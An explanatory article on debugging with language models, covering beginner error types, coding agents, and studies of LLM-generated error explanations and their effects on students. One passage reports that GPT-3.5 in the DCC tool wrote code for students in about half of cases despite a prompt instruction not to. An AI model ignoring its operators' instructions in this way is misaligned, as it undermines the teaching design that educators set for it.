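# Debugging with language models: why beginners' errors are easier than bugs in large software projects

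## What debugging involves, and what an assistant has to work with

Debugging means finding out why a program doesn't do what its author intended and changing it so that it does. A bug is a mistake in the code, such as a missing colon, or a price that one part of a large system treats as including tax and another part doesn't. Many programmers now debug with assistants built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and code and produce text one piece at a time. These assistants explain and fix most beginners' mistakes, but they do less well when a bug's cause lies somewhere in a project of many files. Much of the difference comes from what each step of debugging requires and how much of the necessary information the assistant has.

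### The five steps

A bug can be far from the failure it produces. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, by the computer scientist Andreas Zeller, describes the chain that connects them. When the computer executes a defect in the code, a wrong value ends up somewhere in the program's memory. Zeller calls this wrong value an infection. It may spread to other values and finally produce a failure that somebody notices, or later code may correct it first. Every failure leads back to a defect, though, and Zeller considers repair a smaller part of debugging than tracing the chain back from the symptom, where the failure shows, to the cause, the code that has to change.

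Debugging has five steps. The programmer first reproduces the failure by finding a sequence of actions that triggers it. They then locate the cause, explain how the code there leads to the symptom, and change the code. Finally, they check the change by repeating the actions from the first step and making sure that nothing else has broken.

Explaining is a separate item in the list because a programmer can find the faulty line, change it and see the failure disappear without knowing why. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller uses "diagnosis" only for a theory that explains all earlier observations and predicts future ones, such as that the failure will not return after the fix. Lecture slides from Saarland University use the term "ignorant surgery" for repairs made without such a theory.

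Another set of Saarland University slides divides debugging into seven steps, three of which narrow down the origin of the failure. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) studied twelve professional developers on 17 real tasks and divided debugging into four steps. They treat locating and explaining the bug as a single step, building a mental model of it. On average, this step took 57% of the time spent on a task, compared with 12% for reproducing the failure, 13% for writing the fix and 18% for checking it. In nine of the 17 tasks, the developers tried a fix and then had to go back to working out what was wrong.

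One of the twelve developers was chasing a deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, in an operating-system kernel of more than a million lines. The developer reported knowing less than 5% of the code. The task took 2 hours and 25 minutes, including 52 minutes trying to work out which past change had introduced the bug, and ended when the developer found that the latest version already contained a fix. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and the developers could only bring work they were free to show. Still, the high percentages for finding and understanding bugs fit Zeller's description.

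### Three kinds of mistake

How much evidence a programmer starts with depends on the kind of mistake.

Some programs never start because their code breaks the rules of the language. The compiler (which translates a program before it runs) or interpreter (which runs it directly) prints an error message instead. In Python, which many courses teach first, this is called a syntax error. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* gives the example of a line that begins `while True print('Hello world')`, which is missing a colon after `True`. Python prints the line with small arrows under `print`, where it detected the problem. The colon belongs just before that point, so even here the symptom and the cause are in slightly different places.

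Other code starts running and then crashes, for example because it divides by zero or uses an undefined name. The last line of Python's error message gives the type of error and some detail. Above it is the stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the program failed, with file names and line numbers.

The remaining kind is the logic error, which lets the program run but makes its result wrong. For example, a loop might stop one item early and make the total too low. There is no error message or line number, so only someone who knows the correct total can tell that something is wrong. *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (2023) reports that logic errors are common among students, some of whom choose an approach that could never work, while others misread the task or misunderstand the language. The same paper cites research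 showing that error messages, when there are any, do not always match the underlying cause.

### A program of two lines

The first full program in the textbook Automate the Boring Stuff asks for the user's age and prints what it will be in a year. A beginner's attempt at the same thing might look like this:

```python
age = input("How old are you? ")
print(age + 1)
```

The user types 25 and expects 26. Instead the program stops, and the message ends with this line:

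```
TypeError: can only concatenate str (not "int") to str
```

Here `str` is short for string, Python's word for a piece of text, `int` means a whole number, and to concatenate is to join end to end. The function `input()` always returns text, even when the user types digits, so `age` holds the characters "2" and "5" and not the number 25. The `+` sign adds two numbers or joins two texts, but Python will not mix them. The symptom is in the second line and the cause in the first, where the program should have turned the text into a number:

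```python
age = int(input("How old are you? "))
```

All five steps take a minute or two. Reproducing the failure means running the program and typing 25 again. There are only two lines to search for the cause, and explaining it takes one sentence. The fix adds one function call, and checking it means running the program once more to see whether it prints 26.

Even so, the message isn't enough to determine the right fix. Because it mentions joining text, a reader could convert the 1 to text by writing `print(age + str(1))`. The error would disappear, but the program would print 251. The same message appears in another of the textbook's examples, `'I am ' + 29 + ' years old.'`, where converting the number to text is the right fix. The choice depends on the intended result, which the message does not contain.

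How the mistake shows up also depends on the language. In JavaScript the same mistake would raise no error and the program would produce 251, making it a logic error. In Go the compiler would reject the second line before the program ran.

### What the assistant receives

Suppose the beginner gives a language model the two lines and the message and asks what went wrong. Software first splits this text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text until the answer is complete. The explanation comes from applying patterns the model learned in training to the text in the prompt, without running the beginner's program.

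The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the answer. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, and several of the company's 2026 models accept a million tokens. The age program and its error message need fewer than a hundred tokens, while the kernel in Li and Coblenz's study would need more than ten million, at roughly ten tokens per line.

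A chatbot is a language model used in conversation, and it can work only with what the user types, pastes or uploads. The user therefore does much of the debugging, reproducing the failure beforehand and checking the fix afterwards. Unless the code is only a couple of lines long, the user also has to choose which parts to paste, and so must partly locate the bug before asking.

A coding agent is a language model that can search files, edit them and run commands in a project. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model running in a loop with access to tools, in pursuit of a goal. The model produces only text, but some of that text is a request in a fixed format, such as a request to open a file or run a test. Software called the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. The loop continues until the model's output marks the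 task as finished. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical run of the company's own agent. Given an instruction such as "fix the failing tests", the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits the code, then runs the tests again.

An agent can therefore attempt all five steps. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an unsuccessful repair can supply evidence for the next one. The context window still limits the agent, because every file and test result takes up room in it. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and detailed early instructions may be lost. Agents are also no longer used only by specialists. Robbes and colleagues looked for traces of them in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted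 one by February 2026.

The contrast between exercises and large projects first became apparent with chatbots, which had only the pasted code to work with. Agents have since partly closed the gap because they can look through a whole project and run it.

### What makes an exercise easy

The age program has five properties that help anyone who tries to debug it, human or machine.

- It is one file. Whatever the cause is, it is somewhere in the text that the user pastes.
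- It has one fault. Once that is gone the program works, and no second bug confuses the evidence.
- The intended result is known. Somebody who types 25 should see 26, and a course exercise normally spells this out. A debugging procedure for novices in *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) begins with reading the requirements, before any look at the code.
- The mistake is common. *A Systematic Review of Common Beginner Programming Mistakes in Data Engineering* (2025) cites fifteen studies that report confusion between types of data, against six for loops and lists that run one place too far or too short. Sjödin (2019), in *Help a noob out*, asked the Python mailing list why a program could not subtract a birth year from 2019; the cause was the same unconverted `input()`, and so was the remedy. Text like this is what language models learn from.
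- The check is instant. Running the program takes a second and shows whether the repair worked.

Each of the later sections takes one of these conditions away.

What an assistant can do under these conditions has changed quickly. *A Survey of LLM-Based Applications in Programming Education* (Pitts, Hridi and Lekshmi-Narayanan, 2025) reports that early evaluations found open-source models useful for syntax and minor slips but weak at locating more complex bugs and at logic errors spread over several lines. In October 2026, *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) tested three current models on short Python programs. The test used solutions to 144 programming puzzles, most of them under 25 lines, to make 610 faulty copies, each with a single one-line fault. A typical fault was a number off by one, or a plus sign where a minus belonged. The models received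 the puzzle description and the faulty code, were told that the code contained exactly one bug, and had to name the line. They could not run anything, so they had about as much information as a chatbot given a pasted exercise. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 99.9% of the faults, the smaller GPT-6 Luna 98.2% and the open-weight Qwen 3.8 98.8%.

Daxerer and colleagues then rewrote the programs without changing what they did. Padding them with dead code and misleading comments made them about five times as long but hardly affected the scores. Rewriting the loops and wrapping conditions in double negatives lowered them more, though the largest drop for any model was 3.8 percentage points. When the models could run the code, the two weaker ones gained 1.5 and 1.3 points on the rewritten programs, and GPT-6.1 Sol had almost no room to improve. So on programs of this size, neither the extra length nor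 being unable to run the code was a serious obstacle. The puzzles had been public since before July 2024, so the models may well have seen them in training, but renaming every variable, which removes much of the word-for-word overlap, barely changed the scores. The experiment left the other advantages in place, since every program came with a precise description, had a single faulty line, and was short enough to read in full.

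## How a language model explains an error message, and how often it is right

A programmer who forgets a closing quotation mark in Python 3.6 gets the message `EOL while scanning string literal`. EOL is short for "end of line", scanning is an early stage in translating a program, and a string literal is text written directly in the code. The message doesn't mention quotation marks. Someone who knows all three terms can work out that one is missing, but a beginner usually can't.

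Besides jargon, common faults in error messages include missing context, imprecise locations and a lack of advice about what to do next (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, *Beyond the Traceback*, 2026). *Compiler Error Messages Considered Unhelpful* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) summarises a research review's recommendations, which include plainer wording, examples of similar errors, hints and a positive tone.

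Since the 1960s, researchers have tried error-message enhancement, which means rewriting or adding to a message so that the programmer can understand and act on it. Before language models, someone had to write each new message by hand, and software then showed it in place of the compiler's own. Some experiments found that students benefited. But *Using Large Language Models to Enhance Programming Error Messages* (Leinonen, Reeves and colleagues, 2022) describes the overall evidence as "not overwhelming", and *dcc --help* (Taylor, Renzella and colleagues, 2023) calls it inconclusive.

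Hand-written explanations took so much work that they never covered the full range of student mistakes. A prewritten explanation also has to fit every program that produces the same message. The message in the age program can call for either of two opposite fixes, so a prewritten explanation would have to describe both and leave the beginner to choose.

### From message to explanation

A language model can write a new explanation for each faulty program. Taylor and colleagues built this into the Debugging C Compiler (DCC), which they use in introductory courses at the University of New South Wales. When a C program fails to compile, or crashes, the student can type `dcc --help`. The tool then does the following:

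1. It collects the source code, the compiler's message and the line number. If the program crashed while running, it adds the values that the variables held at that moment.
2. It adds an instruction to act as a tutor and help the student understand the message, without fixing the program or writing any code.
3. It sends this prompt, which the student never sees, to a language model. In 2023 the model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5.
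4. It prints the answer in the student's window, with a warning that it may be wrong.

One example is a C program that sets aside space for ten numbers, fills it with a loop and prints the first number. C counts positions from 0, but the loop starts at 1, so the first position never gets a value. When compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, the program prints 0 without any warning. DCC stops it and reports an uninitialised variable. GPT-3.5's explanation correctly identifies the position that has no value, then recommends adding a line that sets it to 0. That would remove the error, but the explanation doesn't mention the loop's starting point, which is probably the student's actual mistake.

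Later systems give the model more detailed instructions. In *Narrowing the Gap*, Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues (2025) asked the model for three parts: a sentence restating the message without jargon, a sentence or two on possible causes in the code, and a sentence or two of hints. Other systems also ask for a repaired program, and some check the answer before the student sees it.

### The first measurements, with Codex

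Leinonen and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to improve error messages with large language models. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on code from more than 50 million project repositories. They chose nine Python error messages that students in earlier studies had found especially hard to read. For each message they wrote three programs that produce it: one of a few lines, one with functions and text strings, and a more complex one that used outside libraries, such as one for making games. The prompt contained the program, the message and a request for a plain-English explanation and a fix. They had tried five wordings of the request and kept the one that least often produced an empty answer.

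They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each next token. At 0 the output is nearly the same every time, while at 0.7, the default, the model picks less likely tokens more often. They collected one answer per program at temperature 0 and two at 0.7, for a total of 81. Two researchers with experience teaching beginners rated each answer independently, and their ratings agreed closely.

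The answer contained an explanation in 84% of the ratings and a correct explanation in 48%. It contained a fix in 70% and a correct fix in 33%. The raters considered 54% of the answers an improvement on the original message. This is higher than the share with a correct explanation, partly because one rater sometimes gave credit to a faulty explanation if it pointed the student in the right direction.

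Temperature made a large difference. These are averages over the three kinds of program:

| Share of ratings | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 67% | 39% |
| Correct fix | 40% | 29% |
| Improvement on the original message | 74% | 44% |

The overall score was low partly because two thirds of the answers used the worse temperature setting. Even at temperature 0, though, most answers did not include a correct fix.

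The results also varied by message. Codex explained `can't assign to function call` correctly in 83% of the ratings, but `unexpected EOF while parsing` in only 11%. EOF stands for "end of file", and the message means that the program stops in the middle of something. One of the test programs opened a game window and then ended like this:

```python
def main():
    while True:
```

One program contained a loop whose body nobody had written yet. Codex gave indentation as the cause, and its advice to "add more spaces or tabs to the start of each line" would not help because there was no code to indent. In another program, the mistake was a capital letter, `If` where Python requires `if`, and Codex again gave an answer about indentation. Both wrong answers sounded as confident as the correct ones, so a beginner had no way to tell them apart. Leinonen and colleagues concluded that such explanations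 were not yet ready for use in introductory classes.

The test is a limited baseline. The researchers wrote the programs themselves, put one error in each, and deliberately chose error messages that were hard to read. They also used Python 3.6, which has less clear messages than later versions. For example, a number with a leading zero used to produce `invalid token`, but in newer versions it produces a message that leading zeros are not permitted.

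### What the code adds to the message

*Always Provide Context* (Santos, Prasad and Becker, 2023) measured how much it helps to include the program's code in the prompt. Adding the code raised the share of perfect fixes from 11% to 79%, according to Salmon, Hammer and colleagues (2025). At best, 99% of the explanations and 83% of the fixes were correct.

The age program helps explain why the effect is so large. A model that receives only the error message has to guess which value to convert. The code includes the question "How old are you?", which suggests that `age` should be a number.

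A model that also sees the code can find the error even when the message points to the wrong place. Moraru and colleagues gave each of 103 people one of four short Python programs to repair. In the program that people fixed least often, Python's message pointed to a correct line. The researchers had given the message and the numbered code to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and its rewritten messages identified the right line. Across all four programs, however, the rewritten messages did not significantly help people fix the code. In a study by Santos and Becker (2024), messages from GPT-4 beat the compiler's in only one of six tasks.

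In *Debugging Without Error Messages*, Salmon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the code without the error message, and 70.8% of its explanations were still useful. This figure can't be compared directly with the 11% for prompts without code, because a useful explanation is an easier standard to meet than a perfect fix. Still, it suggests that for mistakes like these, the program contains most of the evidence and the message mainly helps the model find the mistake faster.

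*Addressing Compiler Errors* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, on 100 compiler errors. Both models consistently gave better explanations, though the results also depended on the model version and on whether the query included code or only the message. The models may do better because an answer on Stack Overflow usually concerns somebody else's program, so the beginner still has to work out how it applies.

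### How accuracy changed with newer models

Between April 2022, when Leinonen and colleagues' model was among the newest, and 2023, the measured accuracy rose steeply.

 2,565 students used DCC's help command more than 64,000 times in ten weeks, and Taylor and colleagues drew 400 of the explanations at random for review. Half concerned errors found during compilation and half concerned crashes. Four reviewers with teaching experience rated them:

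| GPT-3.5's explanations, 2023 | Compilation errors | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the concept | 90% | 75% |
| Guidance would solve the problem | 93% | 66% |
| Free of inaccuracies | 78% | 53% |
| Complete | 72% | 39% |

The rise from Codex's 48% can't be credited to better models alone, because the Codex test used Python messages chosen for their difficulty, while these were ordinary student errors in C. The gap between the two columns is easier to interpret because the model and the tool were the same. Taylor and colleagues attribute it to the extra information involved in a crash. To explain a crash, the model has to consider the values in the program at that moment as well as the code. Its explanations were often right in general but wrong in the details, sometimes including which line had the bug. It also wrote code for the student in about half of cases, despite an instruction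 in the prompt not to.

Lee Solano and colleagues later compared models on errors from the same tool. Teaching staff rated explanations of 100 errors and judged 92% of those from GPT-4.1, a model released in April 2025, to be correct, against 86% of those that students had originally received from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini. They also judged that 87% of GPT-4.1's explanations contained all the information a student needed to understand the error. On a larger set of 8,000 errors, a panel of three language models rated 97% of GPT-4.1's explanations and 82% of the original ones correct. The staff's 92% is the safer figure, despite the small sample, because GPT-4.1 was on the panel and may have favoured its own answers. GPT-4.1 also had the newer three-part instruction, so the change of model may not account for all of the improvement.

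The closest evidence for the models of 2026 comes from a test of naming errors rather than explaining them. In *PyMETA*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected Python programs that learners had submitted to a free programming course. Each model received the exercise, a reference solution and the learner's program, but no error message. It had to predict what would happen first when the program ran: a particular type of error, a wrong result, or no error. On 4,865 programs, GPT-3.5 was right 40.3% of the time, GPT-4o 71.5%, GPT-5.5 93.8% and Claude Opus 5 93.3%. Because every model had the same programs and prompt, this comparison shows the progress between generations more clearly than the studies of explanations do. The task is easier in one respect in ordinary use, because Python prints the type of error.

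Programs with several mistakes remained harder. Python stops at the first error, so a student who gets a correct explanation and fixes that error may see another message on the next run. For 97 difficult programs, experts fixed one error at a time and reran the program after each fix, finding almost two types of error per program on average. The four newest models identified the complete set in only 43% to 48% of cases, although their partial answers overlapped heavily with the experts' lists. Tang and colleagues had picked these programs because an older model got them wrong or was unsure about them, so the result doesn't describe typical student code.

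### Examples, further training and checks

Salmon and colleagues tried to improve GPT-3.5's explanations by adding a worked example to the prompt and, separately, by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Neither method made the explanations more accurate, but both reduced the amount of irrelevant text.

Examples helped the older Codex far more than they helped GPT-3.5. In *Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models*, Phung, Cambronero and colleagues (2023) counted an answer as good only if the fix was small and followed Python's rules, and the explanation was complete, correct and easy to understand. They used student programs from TigerJython, a teaching environment, and competition entries from the website Codeforces. Without examples, Codex met this standard in 1% of the TigerJython cases and 3%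 of the Codeforces cases. With three examples, chosen where possible to match the type of error, it met the standard in 39% and 55%. Codex probably needed examples more because it mainly continued text and had to be shown what a good explanation looked like, whereas GPT-3.5 had already been trained to follow instructions.

Fine-tuning has helped small models. Lee Solano and colleagues trained three open models on 40,000 explanations written by GPT-4.1. The share of explanations that teaching staff judged correct rose from 67% to 88% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 74% to 89% for Qwen3-4B. The larger Qwen3-32B stayed at 92%, the same as GPT-4.1. A university could therefore run such a model on its own computers and keep students' code private, with little loss of accuracy.

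A system can also withhold answers that are probably wrong. Phung and colleagues did this in three stages:

1. Codex produces ten candidate repairs. The system discards any that still break Python's rules and keeps the one that changes the student's program least.
2. Codex writes an explanation of that repair.
3. Codex then plays the part of a student. It receives the faulty program and the explanation, but not the repair, and tries ten times to fix the program. If too few attempts match the repair from the first stage, the system shows the student nothing.

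In one case, the repair removed a stray comma, but the explanation told the student to put quotation marks around some text. The repaired program was valid Python, so a check of the code alone would have accepted the answer. The simulated student exposed the mismatch, and the system rejected the explanation.

This check raised the share of good answers among those shown from 39% to 76% for TigerJython and from 55% to 72% for Codeforces. But many students would receive no help, since the system now answered in only 31% of TigerJython cases and 64% of Codeforces cases, down from 93% and 99%. For every 100 TigerJython programs, the number of bad answers shown fell from about 57 to about 7, and the number of good ones from about 36 to about 24. That may be a reasonable trade for beginners who can't recognise a wrong explanation, but it becomes less attractive as models improve, because more of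 the answers the check could withhold are good.

### Why the task suits language models

For most compile-time errors, the prompt contains everything needed for an explanation. The compiler detects these errors from the program's text alone, and the model receives that text along with the compiler's message. DCC's lower scores for crashes are consistent with this. The tool supplied the variables' values at the moment of failure, but the model still had to work out how the program had produced them.

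Beginners' mistakes are also repetitive. In Tang and colleagues' collection, 14,052 programs stopped with a Python error, and 83% of these were syntax, name, type or indentation errors. A model's training data, which includes large amounts of code and discussion about code, probably contains many versions of each. The data doesn't need to include the particular program. The Codeforces programs that Phung and colleagues used were all submitted after Codex's training data ended, and Codex still did better on them than on the TigerJython programs.

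A model can also go wrong by applying a common explanation to a less common mistake. Beginners often have trouble with indentation, which may be why Codex gave wrong explanations for the unfinished loop and the capital letter.

Testing models on languages with less training text is another way to examine how much familiarity matters. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on student programs in OCaml, a language much rarer than Python. The best models' repairs of syntax errors earned the top grade in more than 78% of cases. That grade required good design and readability as well as correct code, so the figure is not directly comparable with those for Python and C. The models were weaker at logic errors and at writing whole assignments. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute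 the models' difficulties to the scarcity of OCaml in training data. They also warn that the test problems differ too much for strict comparisons across languages.

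## Whether better error messages help beginners fix programs and learn

A student who receives a correct explanation can still fail to fix the program or learn from it, because they may skip it, misread it, or follow it without understanding why it works. Studies with students therefore need to measure separately whether the explanation is correct, whether students like it, whether they fix the program sooner, and whether they do better later without it. By 2023, language models usually explained ordinary beginner errors correctly, but the evidence on the other three outcomes is more mixed.

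The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the new error messages. With enough participants, the groups are similar in other respects, so any difference in results is probably due to the messages.

### Fixing the error at hand

The largest trial, *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* (Wang, Mitchell and Piech, 2024), involved 8,762 students from 146 countries in an open-access online course for beginners. It compared standard error messages with several enhanced kinds. For one kind, an OpenAI GPT model wrote the message when the error occurred. Another kind drew on the course's discussion forum.

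The GPT messages helped most. Wang and colleagues report that students who received them repeated an error on the next attempt 23.1% less often than students with standard messages, and needed 34.8% fewer additional attempts to resolve an error. These are relative reductions, so if 30 in 100 students would normally repeat an error, about 23 would with GPT's message, and a student who would have needed three more attempts would need about two. The benefit did not differ significantly across students' social and demographic backgrounds.

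A program can still be wrong after the error is gone, though, as with the version of the age program that prints 251.

Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, used a stricter measure, the share of an exercise's automatic tests that a student's last submission passed. Their trial gave 257 first-semester students at a large European university 141 optional C# programming tasks. All the students saw the compiler's messages. For 129 of them, GPT-4 also explained compiler errors, but only in the first half of each of the course's 14 modules.

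While the explanations were turned on, the GPT-4 group's final scores were 2.9 percentage points higher. "Wheel spinning", which Zhou and colleagues defined as seven or more submissions without solving the task, was 2.5 points less common in that group. The share of tasks solved rose by 2.8 points, just short of statistical significance. On the hardest tasks, the gain in final scores was larger, at 5.9 points, but the drop in wheel spinning was no longer significant.

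These effects are small partly because the explanations had few chances to help. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which fewer than 10% of submissions contained a compiler error. On all other submissions, both groups received the same feedback.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), by Pankiewicz and Baker, describes another trial of explained compiler errors, which used GPT-4o and had 248 students. It reports that students with the explanations resolved errors faster and said they were more focused and less confused and frustrated after an error.

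Santos and Becker found much less benefit. They asked 106 students to repair six faulty C programs. For each program, students were randomly assigned to see the error message from the compiler GCC, an explanation handwritten by an expert, or one from GPT-4. Students fixed the program faster with GPT-4 than with GCC in only one task, and they were slower with GPT-4 in another. They were fastest with the handwritten explanations and also rated them highest.

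Every fix that GPT-4 suggested in this trial was correct, so inaccuracy can't explain the result. But the expert who wrote the explanations by hand had the advantage of knowing all six bugs beforehand, which no teacher could do for a whole course.

The trial by Moraru and colleagues also gave people programs that somebody else had written. The 103 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, each saw either Python's own message or one of two rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B. The short rewrite named the likely cause and gave a hint, while the longer one also explained how to reason about the error. Participants had three attempts, and a repair counted only if it passed hidden tests.

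| Share who fixed the program | Python's message | Short rewrite | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled (38 people) | 46% | 54% | 42% |
| More skilled (65 people) | 68% | 82% | 90% |

Across both skill groups, 60% of participants succeeded with Python's message, 71% with the short rewrite and 73% with the longer one. The differences were not statistically significant, but only about 35 people saw each message. A trial would need roughly 240 per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, so the rewrites may have helped even though this trial couldn't show it. The trial is also weak evidence about beginners, since most participants were in the more skilled group.

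*Enhancing Programming Error Messages in Real Time with Generative AI* (2024) describes a classroom tool that gave students ChatGPT's feedback on compiler errors, crashes and logic errors. The feedback did not necessarily improve the tool, and its usefulness depended heavily on the design of the interface.

### Hints and failing test cases

When a program runs but gives a wrong result, there is no error message to rewrite. An assistant can still offer a hint or a failing test case, which is an input that makes the program produce the wrong output. For the JavaScript version of the age program, a failing test case would be the input 25 with the expected output 26. A hint might be that the program treats the age as text.

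In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) compared hints and failing test cases, both generated by GPT-4o mini, in a Python course at a US university in autumn 2025. Their data cover 6,693 submissions by 215 students. Students always learned which of the instructor's tests their program had passed. After a failed submission, they might also receive a hint, a failing test case, or nothing more. Assignment was random, and the system reassigned students between labs so that nobody kept an advantage all term.

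Students who received hints had 2.33 times the odds of eventually solving a problem as students who received no AI feedback. For example, if 80 in 100 students would succeed without help, the odds are four to one, and 2.33 times those odds would mean that about 90 in 100 succeed. Students who received hints also progressed slightly faster, with a 9% higher chance of success at any given attempt. Feedback in the form of failing test cases did not reliably improve either measure.

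The AI feedback rarely had an immediate effect. After a hint, 34.5% of next submissions passed more tests than the one before, compared with 32.7% after a test case and 31.4% with no AI feedback. These differences were not statistically significant.

The test cases did worse than the hints partly because many of them were faulty. Only 66% were valid, meaning that the student's program failed them and a correct program passed. Another 24% were wrong, because even the correct program failed them, and 10% exposed no fault in the student's program. GPT-4.1 rated 92.5% of a sample of 442 hints as helpful, though human reviewers might have rated fewer of them helpful.

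Even valid test cases did not reduce the number of further submissions. Heickal and Lan suggest that beginners lack the debugging skills to use them. A failing test case gives students a clear symptom, but they still have to find the cause, whereas a hint helps them find it.

Heickal and Lan call all these results associations, despite the random assignment. Students received help only after a failed submission, so the amount they received depended partly on how well they were doing.

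The amount of guidance in a hint may matter too. Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, tested three formats in an online web development course, all written by GPT-4o. For each assignment, chance decided which format a student saw, if any. The following figures are estimates relative to students who saw only the ordinary error output:

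| Format | Time to solution | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One problem, with advice on fixing it | 19% less | 9% fewer |
| Up to three problems, without advice | 18% less | 18% fewer |
| Up to three problems, with advice | 11% less | 16% fewer |

The format with the most information saved the least time. The help didn't change how many students eventually solved an assignment, since nearly all of them did so anyway. The estimates cover only assignments that students solved within 30 minutes, so they don't measure the effect on students who gave up or took longer.

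Part of the course taught web technologies that were newer than GPT-4o's training data, so its advice was sometimes out of date. Of the 31 messages students marked as poor, 12 recommended fixes for an older version of the technology. A description of the problem was still useful in these cases, which may be why the format without advice did best on the newer material.

### What students prefer

In Moraru and colleagues' trial, participants rated the short rewrite better than Python's message on sentence structure and vocabulary, and found it less mentally demanding. Judged by ratings alone, the trial would have been a clear success for the model. The more skilled participants considered the longer rewrite wordier than Python's message, yet 19 of the 21 who received it fixed the program.

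Students can prefer the less effective message. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Santos, Salmon and Hammer (2025) that compared explanations from ordinary GPT-4o with those from a fine-tuned version. Participants fixed errors faster with the fine-tuned model's explanations but preferred the ordinary ones.

Santos and Becker's handwritten explanations did best on both student preference and performance, so the two don't always conflict. But a course that chooses its assistant by surveying students could easily choose one that helps them less.

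How often students ask for help is also a poor measure of how well it works. In *Closing the Loop* (2025), 87% of students requested AI hints, making 673 requests in all. Of the three types of hint, debugging hints received the most unhelpful ratings, at 26%, and were the only type that led students to ask an instructor for further help.

Students' opinions still matter because beginners who feel less confused and frustrated after an error may be more likely to continue with a course, even if they don't fix that error sooner. The trials here were not designed to test this.

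### After the help is withdrawn

A student who fixes more programs with an assistant may be learning from its explanations or just following them. Having the student fix programs without the assistant would show which.

Zhou and colleagues withdrew the explanations in the second half of every module (69 of the 141 tasks in total). Almost all the benefits disappeared, but students who had previously received explanations were still less likely to take an unusually long time on difficult tasks.

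The evidence for this loss is stronger for wheel spinning than for final scores. Without the explanations, wheel spinning was 1.9 points more common in the GPT-4 group than in the control group. The margin of error runs from about 1 point less common to 5 points more common, which rules out a continued reduction of 2.5 points. Final scores were 1.6 points higher in the GPT-4 group, but the margin of error runs from about −2 to +5, which is consistent with either no lasting benefit or the whole original gain.

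The design may also have given students little to learn from, because the explanations covered only compiler errors, which were uncommon, and stopped halfway through each module. Zhou and colleagues add that many students had never programmed before and may have found it hard to absorb the explanations.

An earlier experiment by Pankiewicz and Baker (2023) was more encouraging. Students who had previously received hints solved eight tasks without hints faster than the control group did. However, *It's Complicated* notes that the hint group's submissions were at first correct less often than the control group's, a difference that shrank as students resubmitted.

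*It's Complicated* looked at how students did on a final project in the same kind of web development course. Between January and May 2026, students could opt in to automatic feedback from GPT-5-mini on ordinary exercises. The paper compared results on project steps where nobody received this feedback. Students solved 95.6% of the steps when they had received it earlier in the same part of the course, and 98.1% when they hadn't.

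The two groups probably differed from the start, so this result may not mean that the feedback harmed learning. On project steps they began before their first AI feedback, the students who later received it already needed more attempts than the others (a median of 1.5 against 1.0). Their results on later steps showed no clear change. Students who were having more difficulty may have been more likely to opt in and to make the mistakes that triggered feedback.

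Stronger evidence that help can impair learning comes from an experiment where the help went beyond error messages. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 participants worked on programming tasks in C, 29 of them with ChatGPT. All of them then took a quiz on what they remembered, and another 48 hours later.

| Average score | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
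| Quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Quiz after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

Right after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. This may be partly because the ChatGPT group had less practice. On one task, they worked for 5.9 minutes on average, while people without AI worked for 11.4.

These figures don't apply directly to error messages, because an explanation of one compiler error leaves most of the programming to the student. Even broader help does not always lead to worse results later. *It's Complicated* also cites a controlled study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17, who wrote better code while they had an AI code generator. In tests without it, both immediately afterwards and a week later, their overall scores did not differ significantly from those of learners who had practised without the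 generator.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why some found a clear benefit and others did not.

| Trial | Whose program | Model | Main measure | Benefit with help on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Student's own | OpenAI GPT | Repeated errors, attempts | Clear |
| Zhou and colleagues | Student's own | GPT-4 | Final score, wheel spinning | Small |
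| Heickal and Lan | Student's own | GPT-4o mini | Eventual success | Hints only |
| Santos and Becker | Supplied | GPT-4 | Time to fix | One task in six |
| Moraru and colleagues | Supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Successful repair | None detected |

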